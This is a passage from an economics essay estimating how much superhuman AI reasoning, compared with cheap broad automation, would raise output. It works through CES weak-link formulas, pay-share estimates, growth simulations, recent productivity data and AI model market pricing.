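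American employers paid about $10.85 trillion in wages and salaries, according to the Bureau's figures. The next table splits that total into three groups of occupations and gives a low, middle and high guess for the share of paid time that meets the rule. The guesses and the resulting totals are the author's own estimates, and no published study has tested them.

| Occupations | Total pay | Low | Middle | High |
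|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management, computing and mathematics, engineering, science, law | $2.85 trillion | 10% | 25% | 60% |
| Business and finance, health practitioners, education, arts and media, social services | $3.02 trillion | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| All other occupations | $4.98 trillion | 0% | 2% | 5% |
| **Share of all pay** | **$10.85 trillion** | **4%** | **10%** | **25%** |

In the middle case, a quarter of $2.85 trillion is about $710 billion, a tenth of $3.02 trillion is about $300 billion, and 2% of $4.98 trillion is about $100 billion. The total is $1.11 trillion, or 10% of all pay.

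The guesses for the first group come from the studies of software developers. Designing systems and about half of debugging take up roughly 10% of a developer's week. All coding, debugging and design take up about 25%, and the broadest definition of coding raises the share to 60%. Applying these shares to managers, scientists and lawyers is speculative, because they divide their time differently.

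The second group gets lower shares because many of its members mostly apply methods that their profession has already worked out. Registered nurses earn $343 billion in total, compared with $227 billion for physicians and surgeons. Nurses also make difficult judgements, but a hospital that is short of nurses usually needs more of them before it needs cleverer ones. The remaining occupations get a small share to account for reasoning such as a mechanic tracing a fault or a supervisor replanning a shift.

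Managers affect the estimate most, because they earn $1.62 trillion, or 15% of all pay. The middle estimate of 10% assumes that 25% of their time meets the rule. It would fall to 8% if only 10% of their time did, and rise to about 12.5% if 40% did. Better records of how managers spend their time would therefore narrow the estimate more than better records for any other group.

The wage data leaves out many bonuses and the self-employed, including partners in many law firms and medical practices. It also calculates most annual pay as if everyone worked full time, which overstates the earnings of part-time cashiers and waiters. For these reasons, the share of pay that goes to highly paid thinking jobs is probably a little higher than the table shows.

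The first two groups of occupations receive 54% of all pay, and most people would say that workers in these groups think for a living. Much of that pay is for meetings, paperwork, lessons that teachers have given before and checks that the law requires, so counting whole jobs would give a much larger number.

### Counting only the top decisions

A few of the hours that meet the rule can matter far more than the rest, as with the choice of design in the ten-day project. If we count only the most important decisions in each job, the share of time is very small.

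Suppose such decisions take two hours of a 40-hour week in the first group of occupations, one hour in the second and none in the rest. They would account for 5% of the first group's pay and 2.5% of the second's, or 2% of all pay. Those hours are guesses too, but any plausible assumption gives a small share. If only chief executives' decisions counted, the total would be at most their entire salaries, which are $55 billion, or 0.5% of all pay.

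This calculation spreads pay evenly over the working week, but employers may be paying mostly for the important hours. The average lawyer earns $185,840, so two hours of a 40-hour week would account for about $9,300. Employers pay about $116,000 more for a lawyer than for a paralegal, who helps lawyers prepare cases and earns $69,700 on average. They wouldn't do that if the lawyer contributed only two slightly better hours a week.

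We can apply the same idea to the whole economy by counting only the pay above the national average of $69,770. Eight of the 22 major occupation groups pay more than that on average, with managers and lawyers at the top. The eight groups' extra pay adds up to $2.0 trillion, or 18% of all pay.

That is too high as a measure of judgement alone, since the extra pay also reflects years of training, unpleasant responsibility and licences that keep competitors out. But it shows that 2% is probably too low. If employers pay mainly for a few decisions, the share of pay that depends on them could be close to the middle estimate of 10%, even though they take very little time.

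## How much would total output rise if thinking were no longer scarce?

The economy's gain from making one kind of work unlimited would depend on both the share of pay that goes to that work and σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for a shortage of the others. Jones and Tonetti combine the two in a short formula.

To derive it, take the CES formula from the first section, raise both sides to the power (σ−1)/σ, and divide both sides by the left-hand side. This gives

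$$1 = \sum_i \alpha_i \left(\frac{Y_i}{Y}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}$$

Each term in the sum is the cost share of one task, provided that firms pay for a task what a little more of it would add to output. Now suppose that tasks with a combined cost share of s become unlimited. When σ is below 1 the power is negative, so the terms for those tasks shrink to zero and the other terms add up to only 1 − s. Output has to rise until they add up to 1 again, which happens at

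$$\frac{Y_{\text{new}}}{Y} = \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

At σ = 0.5 the power is 1. Analysis took 20% of the time in the ten-day project, so the formula gives 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25, the same 25% gain as before.

Jones and Tonetti first apply the formula to software, which makes up about 2% of American GDP. Unlimited software would raise GDP by about 2% if σ is 0.5, by 1% if it is 0.3 and by 6% if it is 0.75.

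Their second case is all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker with a computer could do. Workers receive about two thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti assume AI takes over work that earns half of that, or one third of GDP. Output would rise by 19% at σ = 0.3 (which they round down to 18%), 50% at σ = 0.5, and 238% at σ = 0.75.

So the result depends at least as much on σ as on how much work AI takes over. At 0.7, the highest of the estimates in the first section, unlimited cognitive work would raise output by 158%. But those estimates are upper limits on σ, so the smaller gains are more likely.

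### When people move to the remaining work

The formula assumes that nothing else changes. If AI takes over the work of 20 people in a firm of 100, it assumes the other 80 carry on as before and the 20 do nothing. That may be roughly right for the first year or two.

Over a longer period, the 20 would find other work. If they were as productive as the people already doing it, each remaining task would get 25% more labour, since 100/80 is 1.25. More generally, output rises by a further factor of 1/(1−s), and the power in the formula changes from σ/(1−σ) to 1/(1−σ), the same as in Benjamin Jones's model of research.

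The table shows how many times larger output becomes under each assumption.

| Cost share of the unlimited tasks | σ = 0.3, nobody moves | σ = 0.3, people and capital move | σ = 0.5, nobody moves | σ = 0.5, people and capital move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.16 | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| 20% | 1.10 | 1.38 | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| One third | 1.19 | 1.78 | 1.50 | 2.25 |

Moving people and capital matters more than the choice between these two values of σ. In the bottom row, it raises the gain at σ = 0.3 from 19% to 78%. But the second version is optimistic, because an accountant who retrains as an electrician will be slower than an experienced electrician for years, and an office tower can't become a factory.

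The gains also grow much faster as the cost share approaches 100%. At σ = 0.3, with people and capital free to move between tasks, output rises to 2.7 times its original level if the unlimited tasks account for half of all spending, and to 72 times if they account for 95%. This is why Charles Jones thinks growth will speed up a lot only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

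### What the estimated pay share implies

In the previous section, we guessed that 4%, 10% or 25% of pay goes to hours in which better thinking would clearly improve the finished work. The formula uses shares of GDP, so we multiply these figures by two thirds, the share of GDP that goes to workers. The next table shows the resulting gains in output.

| Guess | Share of pay | Share of GDP | σ = 0.3, nobody moves | σ = 0.3, people move | σ = 0.5, nobody moves | σ = 0.5, people move |
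|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4% | 2.7% | 1% | 4% | 3% | 6% |
| Middle | 10% | 6.7% | 3% | 10% | 7% | 15% |
| High | 25% | 16.7% | 8% | 30% | 20% | 44% |

The middle guess, with σ at 0.3 and people moving, is that unlimited thinking would raise output by 10%. American productivity growth at its recent pace would raise output by about as much in four and a half years. The calculation also assumes unlimited thinking is free, although AI needs chips and electricity that the economy could use for other things.

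These figures are a poor measure of what superhuman reasoning would add because the formula removes the limits on both the volume and the quality of thinking. Some of the gain would come from having many more ordinary analysts, and the formula can't separate that from the gain due to better ones.

The calculation also leaves out the benefit that better thinking brings to everything else, as the better design did in the ten-day project. Jones and Tonetti's model has a term for this benefit that multiplies all output, but the calculation holds it constant. If better reasoning raised that term by 5%, output would rise by a further 5% whatever the value of σ. Nobody has a good estimate of the size of this effect.

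### Seventy years of automation and the next fifty

If better thinking also leads to inventions, further gains would follow the one-off gain. Jones and Tonetti study this by measuring the effects of past automation and using the results to simulate the future.

They find that most growth came from machines taking over new tasks. Since 1950, machines in American private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. But because of weak links, improving machines without giving them new tasks would soon have added very little. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (TFP) up to 2023 would not have happened, even if the machines had improved just as quickly.

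The weak point is the measure of automation. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge which ones machines were doing in each decade. By this measure, the automated share in private business rose from about one third in 1950 to 81% in 2023. If machines actually took over tasks at half that pace, the data would no longer show that machines improved much faster than people. The minimum gap between their rates of improvement would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

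In the simulation, part of each year's output funds research, which produces ideas that improve machines. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and funds more research. Each round of this loop speeds up the next, but the tasks that people still do slow the loop down. The simulations keep σ at 0.3.

In the first simulation, AI continues the historical pattern of private business. Growth in income per person rises from 2.0% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, people are 13% richer than they would have been with constant growth. Whether machines can eventually do every task hardly matters for the next 75 years, because the economy wouldn't get close to that point in that time.

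The second simulation assumes that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where they improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless people always have to do some essential tasks. Actual incomes can't be infinite, so the date marks when growth becomes too fast for the model to describe.

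Jones and Tonetti regard the two simulations as extremes and expect something in between. They also label the paper preliminary, and its results have changed between drafts. In their February 2026 talk, as summarized in Balsinde's *Past Automation and Future AI*, explosive growth was about 75 years away. The dates above are from the March draft.

### Does the model underrate AI?

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) calls the paper a reasonable account of past automation but doubts that it will persuade people who expect AI to transform the economy soon. Several of his objections concern how the model treats invention. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task in a fixed pattern, whereas companies have strong reasons to aim their research at whichever tasks hold them back.

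But companies had the same reasons throughout the past seventy years, so the historical pace of automation already reflects them. The objection matters most if AI makes it easier to aim research. Coey thinks it might, because AI can help scientists combine earlier work and search through hypotheses more efficiently. The model's research settings come from a period without such help.

Because the model has a single stock of ideas, it also can't represent AI that improves AI. It treats an advance in training methods the same as an advance in farm machinery, so it leaves out the feedback loop in AI research, which could turn out to be strong.

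Coey also suggests counting AI agents as "digital workers" whose number can grow much faster than the human population. That would remove the main drag on growth in the model, the slow growth of human labour. But digital workers relieve a bottleneck only if they can do the task, and software agents can't, for example, rewire a building.

In the model, a machine either does a task completely or contributes nothing to it. Coey points out that people and machines often do a task together, and an electrician who shows an AI a photograph of an old fuse box may find the fault in half the time. If AI speeds up enough of the remaining human tasks in this way, weak links would hold the economy back less than the model predicts. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

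A July 2026 post on the blog Bayesian Investor disagrees mainly about robots. The blogger expects economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because they expect robots to do general-purpose work as well as a typical person by about the end of this decade. The remaining weak links would then be inputs such as energy, which investment can expand much faster than the number of workers can grow. On this view σ hardly matters, since it measures how much the tasks left to people hold back output, and people would have no essential tasks left.

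Jones and Tonetti's model would also produce explosive growth if machines could do everything, so they and the blogger disagree mostly about timing. Their examples of work that people will probably do for at least several decades include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. The blogger expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires.

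The blogger is right that the historical data, some of which ends in 2017, barely reflects recent AI. But the main evidence for the early date is METR's finding that AI can complete longer and longer software tasks, and the blogger assumes that physical work will follow the same curve.

### Intelligence and physical work

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, treat physical work as the lasting bottleneck. One is an AI expert and the other an economist, and they wanted to find out which assumptions divide their fields.

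Kording and Marinescu split the economy into two sectors. The intelligence sector covers work that people can do remotely, and the physical sector covers work that needs a person or machine on site. Surgeons and classroom teachers belong to the physical sector, however much thinking their work requires. The two sectors' outputs combine through the CES formula. With σ below 1, even unlimited output from the intelligence sector can raise total output only to a fixed multiple of P, the output of the physical sector. Only more physical workers, machines or materials can raise that limit. Kording and Marinescu call this intelligence saturation. In a school, for example, AI can keep improving the lesson materials, but a teacher still has to get a class of children to use them.

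They set σ at 0.6, the middle of a range of estimates for how easily American manufacturers substitute machines for workers. They acknowledge that nobody has directly measured σ between intelligence and physical work.

A rough calculation shows how much this choice matters. Manual occupations receive about 30% of earnings. If the other 70% pays for intelligence work, that work accounts for about 47% of GDP. Under Jones and Tonetti's first formula, making it unlimited would multiply output by 2.6 if σ is 0.6, but by only 1.3 if σ is 0.3. Both figures are somewhat too high because the 70% includes the pay of surgeons and teachers.

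Kording and Marinescu cite several kinds of evidence for diminishing returns to intelligence. For example, the amount each researcher contributes to economic growth is falling by 8 to 10% a year, and among the top 3% of earners, people with higher pay have slightly lower cognitive ability. But neither fact shows that a shortage of physical inputs is the cause. Research may have slowed because the remaining problems are harder to think through, which would make better reasoning more valuable.

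The ceiling also depends on holding the physical sector constant. Companies would probably build more machines and factories if intelligence were abundant and physical production scarce, and the ceiling rises in proportion to P. The supply of robots suggests this would take time. The average price of an industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, or around 5% a year, and the fall has slowed. By comparison, Kording and Marinescu note that the price of getting an AI model to do a given task halves roughly every six months. But a robot's price is a poor guide to what better software will allow it to do, and the Bayesian Investor forecast relies on software.

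People could also replace physical goods with virtual ones, as when a video call replaces a business trip. That would raise σ, and if σ rose above 1, there would be no ceiling on output. Kording and Marinescu therefore argue that people who expect AI to transform the economy and people who expect a modest effect are really disagreeing about how far thinking can replace physical work.

In their model, people crowd into physical jobs as AI takes over intelligence work, and in the baseline simulation wages first rise and then fall even as total output keeps growing. With twice as much physical capital, wages rise further before they fall.

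### Forecasts for the next ten years

Other economists have estimated how much AI will add to growth over about a decade, based on the tasks it can help with now. Jones and Tonetti cite two estimates from 2024. Daron Acemoglu found that AI would raise TFP growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his inputs and estimated 0.7 points.

In an Anthropic study of a million conversations, Appel and colleagues estimate a gain of 1.8 percentage points a year. They use Hulten's theorem, weighting the gain on each task by its share of pay, and assume that the total gain arrives evenly over ten years.

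They then multiply the time saved on each task by Claude's success rate, because Claude fails at some tasks. The theorem also ignores bottlenecks. A teacher who plans lessons faster still spends as many hours in the classroom. To account for this, they recalculate with σ = 0.5 between the tasks within each occupation.

| Estimate | Extra growth per year, in percentage points | Extra output after ten years |
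|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Less than 0.1 | Less than 1% |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.7 | 7% |
| Appel and colleagues, no corrections | 1.8 | 20% |
| After failed tasks | 1.0 to 1.2 | 10 to 13% |
| After bottlenecks (σ = 0.5) | 0.7 to 0.9 | 7 to 9% |
| After both corrections | 0.6 to 0.8 | 6 to 8% |

The lower corrected figures come from businesses that connect Claude directly to their own software, and the higher ones from people who use it as a chatbot. The first two rows show TFP and the rest show labour productivity (output per hour). Labour productivity rises by more than TFP because companies invest in more equipment as they become more productive. If workers receive two thirds of income, 1.8 points of labour productivity corresponds to about 1.2 points of TFP, and the fully corrected figures to 0.4 to 0.5 points, a little below Aghion and Bunel's estimate.

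Appel and colleagues correct for bottlenecks within occupations but not between them, so in their calculation a faster programmer never has to wait for a lawyer. Correcting for both would lower the figures further. But if σ within occupations were 1.5 instead of 0.5, so that workers could concentrate on the tasks AI speeds up most, the uncorrected 1.8 would rise to between 2.2 and 2.6.

The cutoff for which tasks to count matters even more. The study counts only tasks that appear at least 200 times in the million conversations and assumes that AI does nothing for the rest. Appel and colleagues chose this cutoff because it reproduces the 1.8 points from Anthropic's earlier study. With a cutoff of 15, the estimate would be about 5 points a year. The true figure depends on whether a few conversations about a task mean that a whole occupation will soon use AI for it.

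All of these estimates are based on AI's abilities when the researchers collected their data, which for Appel and colleagues was November 2025. They forecast what happens as more people use existing tools. AI that reasons much better would succeed at more tasks and handle new ones.

### What the national figures show so far

American output per hour has grown faster since the pandemic than it did in the 2010s. Syverson (2026) puts the pace at about 2.2% a year from mid-2022. The timing suggests that AI alone did not start the pickup, because AI investment was still small relative to the economy when it began, while people were already changing jobs and founding businesses more often.

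In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI's effect on national productivity has been small and that the pickup probably has causes that predate generative AI. They did most of the analysis in June 2026, when most firms used AI lightly or not at all. In another Federal Reserve study, *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) find that a few industries account for most of the pickup. Productivity has grown faster in industries that use more AI, but this explains little of the national change.

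Productivity can also rise without any new technology. A restaurant that fills its empty tables serves more meals per hour with the same cooks. Federal Reserve research described in International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026) attributes much of the recent rise to heavier use of equipment and labour and to more investment.

Researchers at the St. Louis Fed made a higher estimate, that generative AI had raised productivity by 1.1% between 2022 and late 2024 (Fortune, 2026). Productivity grew by 1.6% in 2023 and 2.3% in 2024, so AI would account for more than a quarter of that growth. If the estimate is right, AI added more in two years than Acemoglu's forecast allows for in ten. But Kording and Marinescu cite a survey from the same period in which workers reported that AI had saved them time equal to 1.4% of all working hours. The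 Copilot trial suggests that saved time may not lead to more finished work.

AI has improved a great deal since 2024, but growth has not sped up yet. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports growth of 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, slightly below Syverson's trend. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports an annual rate of 3.6% for that quarter alone, but single quarters swing widely. Manufacturing productivity rose at a rate of only 0.3%. All three rates are below the 4.2% at which growth starts in the simulation where the whole economy behaves like computing.

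The information sector, which includes software, is an exception. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) shows that the sector's productivity has grown much faster than usual since generative AI appeared, and much faster than the whole economy's. Based on the trials and usage records, we would expect the first gains here. But some of the growth may come from selling AI rather than using it, since Carollo and colleagues find that AI model makers already account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output.

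Slow adoption and weak links would both produce small national gains. If slow adoption is the problem, companies that already use AI heavily should keep pulling ahead as their tools improve, whereas weak links should make their gains level off, as the gains in finished software did in the studies of programmers.

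## Is superhuman reasoning worth more than cheap routine labour?

AI can improve in depth, by outperforming the best people at a few tasks, or in breadth, by roughly matching ordinary workers at many tasks for very little money. Breadth seems to be worth more when the weakest links in a process limit its output.

Suppose a firm's product needs ten equally important tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 0.5. If AI makes one task a hundred times as productive, output rises by 11%, and further improvement in that task adds almost nothing. If AI instead makes five tasks twice as productive, output rises by 33%.

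The value of deeper reasoning depends heavily on which task it improves. When that task is choosing what to make, a better choice multiplies the value of the other nine tasks, as the better design did in the ten-day project, so a product worth 50% more raises output by 50%.

### Where scarce genius goes

*Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) models a manager who assigns questions to two kinds of worker. Routine workers apply what people already know, like a junior doctor working through the standard causes of a cough. Geniuses create new knowledge, like a specialist diagnosing symptoms that no textbook describes.

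The model puts all questions on a line. Everybody knows the answer to the question in the middle, and that answer helps less with questions further away. At a distance d from the middle, the two kinds of worker produce

$$V_{\text{routine}} = 1 - \frac{d}{q}, \qquad V_{\text{genius}} = 1 - \eta d^2$$

An exact answer is worth 1. A routine worker can usefully guess up to a distance q, and beyond that does better to give no answer. A genius always finds the exact answer, but the effort grows with the square of the distance, at a rate set by η (eta).

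In the table's example, q is 0.25 and the furthest question is 0.5 from the middle. For human geniuses, η is 2.

| Distance from the known answer | Routine worker | Human genius | What the genius adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The manager has plenty of routine workers but few geniuses, so the geniuses should go where they add the most, which in this example is at 0.25, the edge of what routine workers can handle. Close to the middle, a junior doctor does nearly as well as a specialist. At the far end, the effort of finding the answer uses up half its value. If that effort grows fast enough with distance, the best place for a genius is slightly inside the edge.

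Agrawal and colleagues add an unlimited supply of AI geniuses, which work like human ones but may need more effort. Suppose their η is 3. In the short run, the firm leaves its routine workers where they are. AI takes over the questions that human geniuses were answering at the edge, and also answers many that nobody had time for. The human geniuses move to the far end, where their lead over AI is 0.25, compared with 0.06 at the edge.

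In the long run the manager also reassigns the routine questions. AI gives better answers than routine workers at every distance except the exact middle, so the routine workers lose all their work. This happens whenever AI's η is at most 1/q² (16 in this example).

In the example, the answers are worth 0.25 in total with routine workers alone and 0.75 with AI geniuses answering everything. More than half of that gain comes from questions that nobody could answer before. But this result depends on questions being spread evenly along the line. If 90% of them fell within the routine workers' range, only an eighth of the gain would come from new answers. A call centre is probably closer to the 90% case, and a research laboratory to the even spread.

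We can learn less about superhuman reasoning from the model than the paper's title suggests, because its AI geniuses are never better than the human ones. If AI's η fell to 1, half the human figure, the value of all answers would be 0.92, compared with 0.83 for an unlimited supply of geniuses at the human level. The gain is only 10% because no answer can be worth more than 1, much as nobody in Kremer's model can do better than make no mistakes.

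The model also assumes that AI geniuses cost nothing to run. If they cost even a little more than routine workers, the manager would keep the routine workers for questions near the middle, where a genius adds only 4%. Because routine workers are already plentiful in the model, adding more has no value, so the model leaves out the whole benefit of breadth.

### Scarce computing power or scarce problems

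Luis Garicano, whose theory of hierarchies treats a firm as a way to share knowledge, wrote a comment on the paper, *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (2025). He argues that the outcome depends on what is scarce once AI is everywhere, which could be computing power or problems, meaning clear tasks that somebody would pay to have done.

If there are more problems than the computers can handle, computing time has a price. People stay valuable because every problem they solve saves computing time. People who know less than the AI work with its help, and people who know more solve the problems it can't.

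If there is more computing power than problems, some computers stand idle and computing time costs nothing. In that case, if AI can finish a job without a person, people who know less than the AI lose their work, and most of the income goes to whoever owns the problems, such as a company with a long list of customers. But if every job still needs a person to use judgement, take responsibility or do something physical, human time is scarce and all the income goes to workers. Their wages also become more equal, because deep knowledge adds less when free AI can supply it.

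Garicano uses radiology as an example of work that still needs a person. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, and by 2017 AI models beat them on some tests. Yet demand for radiologists and their wages are at record highs, because scans vary in practice and someone has to be liable for the result.

Firms can also create new problems for AI to solve. Garicano calls the cost of doing this the packaging cost, which covers specifying the job, supplying the right data, checking the result and making it safe to pay for. Firms keep creating problems as long as solving them with AI earns more than this cost.

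His model can be used to compare better AI with cheaper AI. Suppose a solved problem is worth $100, the AI solves 60% of them, and packaging each problem costs $70. The AI earns $60 per problem on average, so the firm loses money even if computing is free. An AI that solves 80% would make the same work profitable. If packaging cost $40 instead, the AI that solves 60% would be good enough, and more computing power would let firms take on more work.

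Quality matters more than volume when preparing and checking the work is expensive, and less when it is cheap. But quality in this model is the share of problems the AI gets right, and an AI could raise that share a lot without outdoing the best people.

### The case for breadth

In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that the greatest gains from AI would come from automating ordinary work. The essay, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, was a reply to AI company leaders who expected the main benefits to come through research.

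They estimate that research and development (R&D) accounted for only about a fifth of the growth in American labour productivity from 1988 to 2022. Labour productivity grew by 1.9% a year. R&D by private firms added about 0.2 percentage points a year by raising total factor productivity (TFP), and public R&D added an estimated 0.2 points more. About half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment and buildings, and much of the rest came from things like better management and learning on the job.

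Erdil and Barnett then put the labour elasticity of output at about 0.6, which means that 1% more labour raises output by 0.6%. The elasticity for R&D is probably about a fifth of that. Even if R&D caused all TFP growth, as some economists assume, its elasticity would be about 0.3, half that of labour.

Most of the benefit of R&D goes to people other than the company that paid for it, so an AI company can earn more by selling AI for office work than for R&D.

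Their last argument is that research takes much more than reasoning. Of the 14 tasks that O\*NET lists for medical scientists, they judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for six, including only one of the five most important. Because an AI that could do all the others, such as running experiments and working with colleagues, could also do most ordinary jobs, they expect AI to automate a large share of ordinary work before it can fully replace researchers.

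Mathematics is partly an exception to the prediction, since AI has solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve, while most ordinary jobs still need people. But mathematics needs no laboratory, and the prediction was about replacing researchers completely, which AI has not done.

Their figures also support spending on research. By their account, the economy spends about 20 times as much on ordinary labour as on research labour, so adding 1% to ordinary labour costs about 20 times as much as adding 1% to research labour, but raises output only about five times as much. By that rough calculation, an extra dollar spent on research labour raises output about four times as much as an extra dollar spent on ordinary labour.

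The true ratio is probably lower, because equipment accounts for part of R&D's effect and the benefits take years to arrive. It would also fall as spending on research grew. Still, using AI across many kinds of work can produce the larger total benefit even when an additional unit of AI would do more good in research.

### The case for depth

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicts that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He thinks a small number of discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, drive much of the progress in biology. Because the same scientists often make several of them, he suspects that talent is scarcer than money or equipment. If so, adding many more excellent researchers would make such discoveries far more frequent.

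The pattern fits the evidence on star scientists, whose collaborators published less after the star died. But a scientist who has made one great discovery also finds it easier to get money, equipment and good students, so a second discovery isn't clear evidence of talent. Amodei imagines millions of fast copies as well as better minds, so his forecast depends on both breadth and depth. So does Benjamin Jones's model of research, in which the maximum speed-up rises from 2.25 to 225 once AI takes over 90% of the researchers' tasks.

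The main economic argument for superhuman reasoning over routine labour is that everybody can use an idea once someone has found it. An hour of a truck driver's time moves one truck, while a better method for planning routes can save fuel for every truck in the world. Suppose the method saves $1,000 a year for each of a million trucks, and its inventor earns $10 million from it before rivals copy it. The total saving is $1 billion a year, but companies will decide how much to spend on finding such methods based only on the $10 million.

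Cost shares miss most of that benefit because they record what firms pay. The output estimates in the previous section rest on cost shares, so they understate what better research would add. Genius on Demand also leaves the benefit out, because Agrawal and colleagues treat the knowledge a genius creates as "ephemeral". In their example, if an answer at the far end of the line became public, routine workers could also answer the questions around it, which would raise the value of their work by at least half.

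Epoch's growth figures include these shared benefits, at least roughly, so we can use them to compare the two cases. If AI made all research ten times as productive for a decade, and growth from R&D rose in proportion, R&D would add 4 percentage points a year to growth instead of 0.4. Output after ten years would be about 42% higher than otherwise. At σ = 0.3, unlimited cognitive work would add 19% if people didn't move to other jobs and 78% if they did, so the gain from research lies between the two.

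If only a fifth of research sped up tenfold, the gain would be about 7%. Amodei's forecast is mainly about biology and medicine, so 7% is closer to what it implies for the first decade. New drugs and methods would take years to spread, and their benefits would continue after the decade.

However, GDP is a poor measure of those benefits. A drug that lets someone live to 80 instead of 50 adds to GDP mainly through what that person produces in the extra years, but the years are worth far more than that to the patient. Erdil and Barnett mostly measure value by output, while Amodei mostly cares about problems like disease. Both views can be right if most of the economic gain comes from ordinary work and most of the health gain comes from research.

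### What buyers pay for

People's choices between strong and cheap AI models give some evidence of what extra reasoning is worth to them. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines nine tests of office work, programming, factual knowledge and science into an Intelligence Index. The table shows the company's figures for Meta's models, taken from *Meta*, a page that compares them at different effort settings.

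| Model | Score | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder, maximum effort | 44 | $6.95 | 18.0 minutes |
| Muse Wonder, high effort | 41 | $4.56 | 12.9 minutes |
| Muse Spark 1.3, maximum effort | 37 | $2.39 | 15.1 minutes |
| Muse Ember, maximum effort | 36 | $0.14 | 4.2 minutes |

Ember costs about a fiftieth as much as Wonder and scores eight points lower. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) describes it as a model for work that AI agents repeat all day, such as extracting information and reading long documents. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) reports that both models scored about 68% on a test of automating business software. Ember's main weakness is knowledge. It answered only 21% of factual questions correctly, mostly because it declined to answer 64%.

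Neither model is close to the best. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 in November 2026.

The last few points are especially expensive. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that an earlier model, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 65 at $2.72 per task and 66 at $3.76 with maximum effort, a 38% higher cost for one more point. These scores come from an older version of the index, so they can't be compared with those in the table.

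On OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models, most usage went to models well below the best. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, measured this usage in tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. In December 2025 the best model scored above 70 on the index of the time, but 90% of tokens went to models that scored about 60 or less.

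Buyers did not always pick the cheapest model. During 2025 the index score of the model behind the median token rose from 30 to 44, while the average price per token stayed fairly stable. As good models became cheaper, many developers used the savings to buy better ones. Models that anyone can download and run cost about 90% less than others with the same score, yet they usually produced less than a third of tokens. The index may miss qualities that buyers care about, or buyers may trust better-known companies more.

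How much reasoning people bought depended on the work, as the table shows for the month to early December 2025.

| Use | Average score of the models used | Average price per million tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 51 | Not stated |
| Science | 47 | Not stated |
| Trivia | 37 | Not stated |
| Translation | 32 | $0.17 |
| Legal work | Not stated | $0.16 |
| Search engine optimization | Not stated | $1.40 |

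The people who paid most were doing search engine optimization (getting web pages to appear higher in search results), which few would say needs exceptional reasoning. People doing legal work paid the least, though a difficult case can depend on the quality of thinking. They may have been using models to read large numbers of documents, but the data doesn't show what they were doing. Either way, the price people pay is a poor guide to how much deep reasoning their work needs.

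### Most tokens, but not most of the money

Token counts can overstate how important cheap models are to the market. The investor Tomasz Tunguz reports in *Model Release Exhaustion* that about 84% of OpenRouter's tokens go to models below the state of the art. The six models that produce most of those tokens cost about 2.5% as much as Claude Fable 5.

Strong models probably earn most of the revenue, even though cheap models handle most of the volume. If the other 16% of tokens all cost as much as Fable 5, strong models would receive about 88% of the money. If those tokens cost a quarter as much on average, strong models would still receive about two thirds. These are rough guesses because Tunguz doesn't publish spending.

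OpenRouter is also small and unusual. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, put it at just under 1% of the market. About half of its recent tokens went to programming. Its customers are mostly young companies building apps, so a bank or a hospital may choose models differently.

If a lot of routine work were waiting for cheaper AI, price cuts should raise usage sharply. Demirer and colleagues estimate that when one supplier cuts the price of a model by 1%, usage of that supplier's version rises by about 1.1%. Some of that increase comes from other suppliers' customers, so total usage must rise by less. In the short run, lower prices alone probably don't raise total spending. This is what we would expect from Garicano's packaging cost, because a firm that hasn't yet prepared a job for AI can't use more AI for that job just because the price fell. Over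 several years, the response could be much larger.

### Paying for fewer mistakes

A buyer may pay more for a strong model because it does ordinary steps more reliably, which matters in long tasks, where small mistakes can ruin the result. So even a large premium doesn't show that buyers want superhuman reasoning.

Suppose a task has 50 steps, and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the task 60% of the time, while a model that is right 99.9% of the time finishes it 95% of the time. A competent person could do every step, so neither model reasons better than people.

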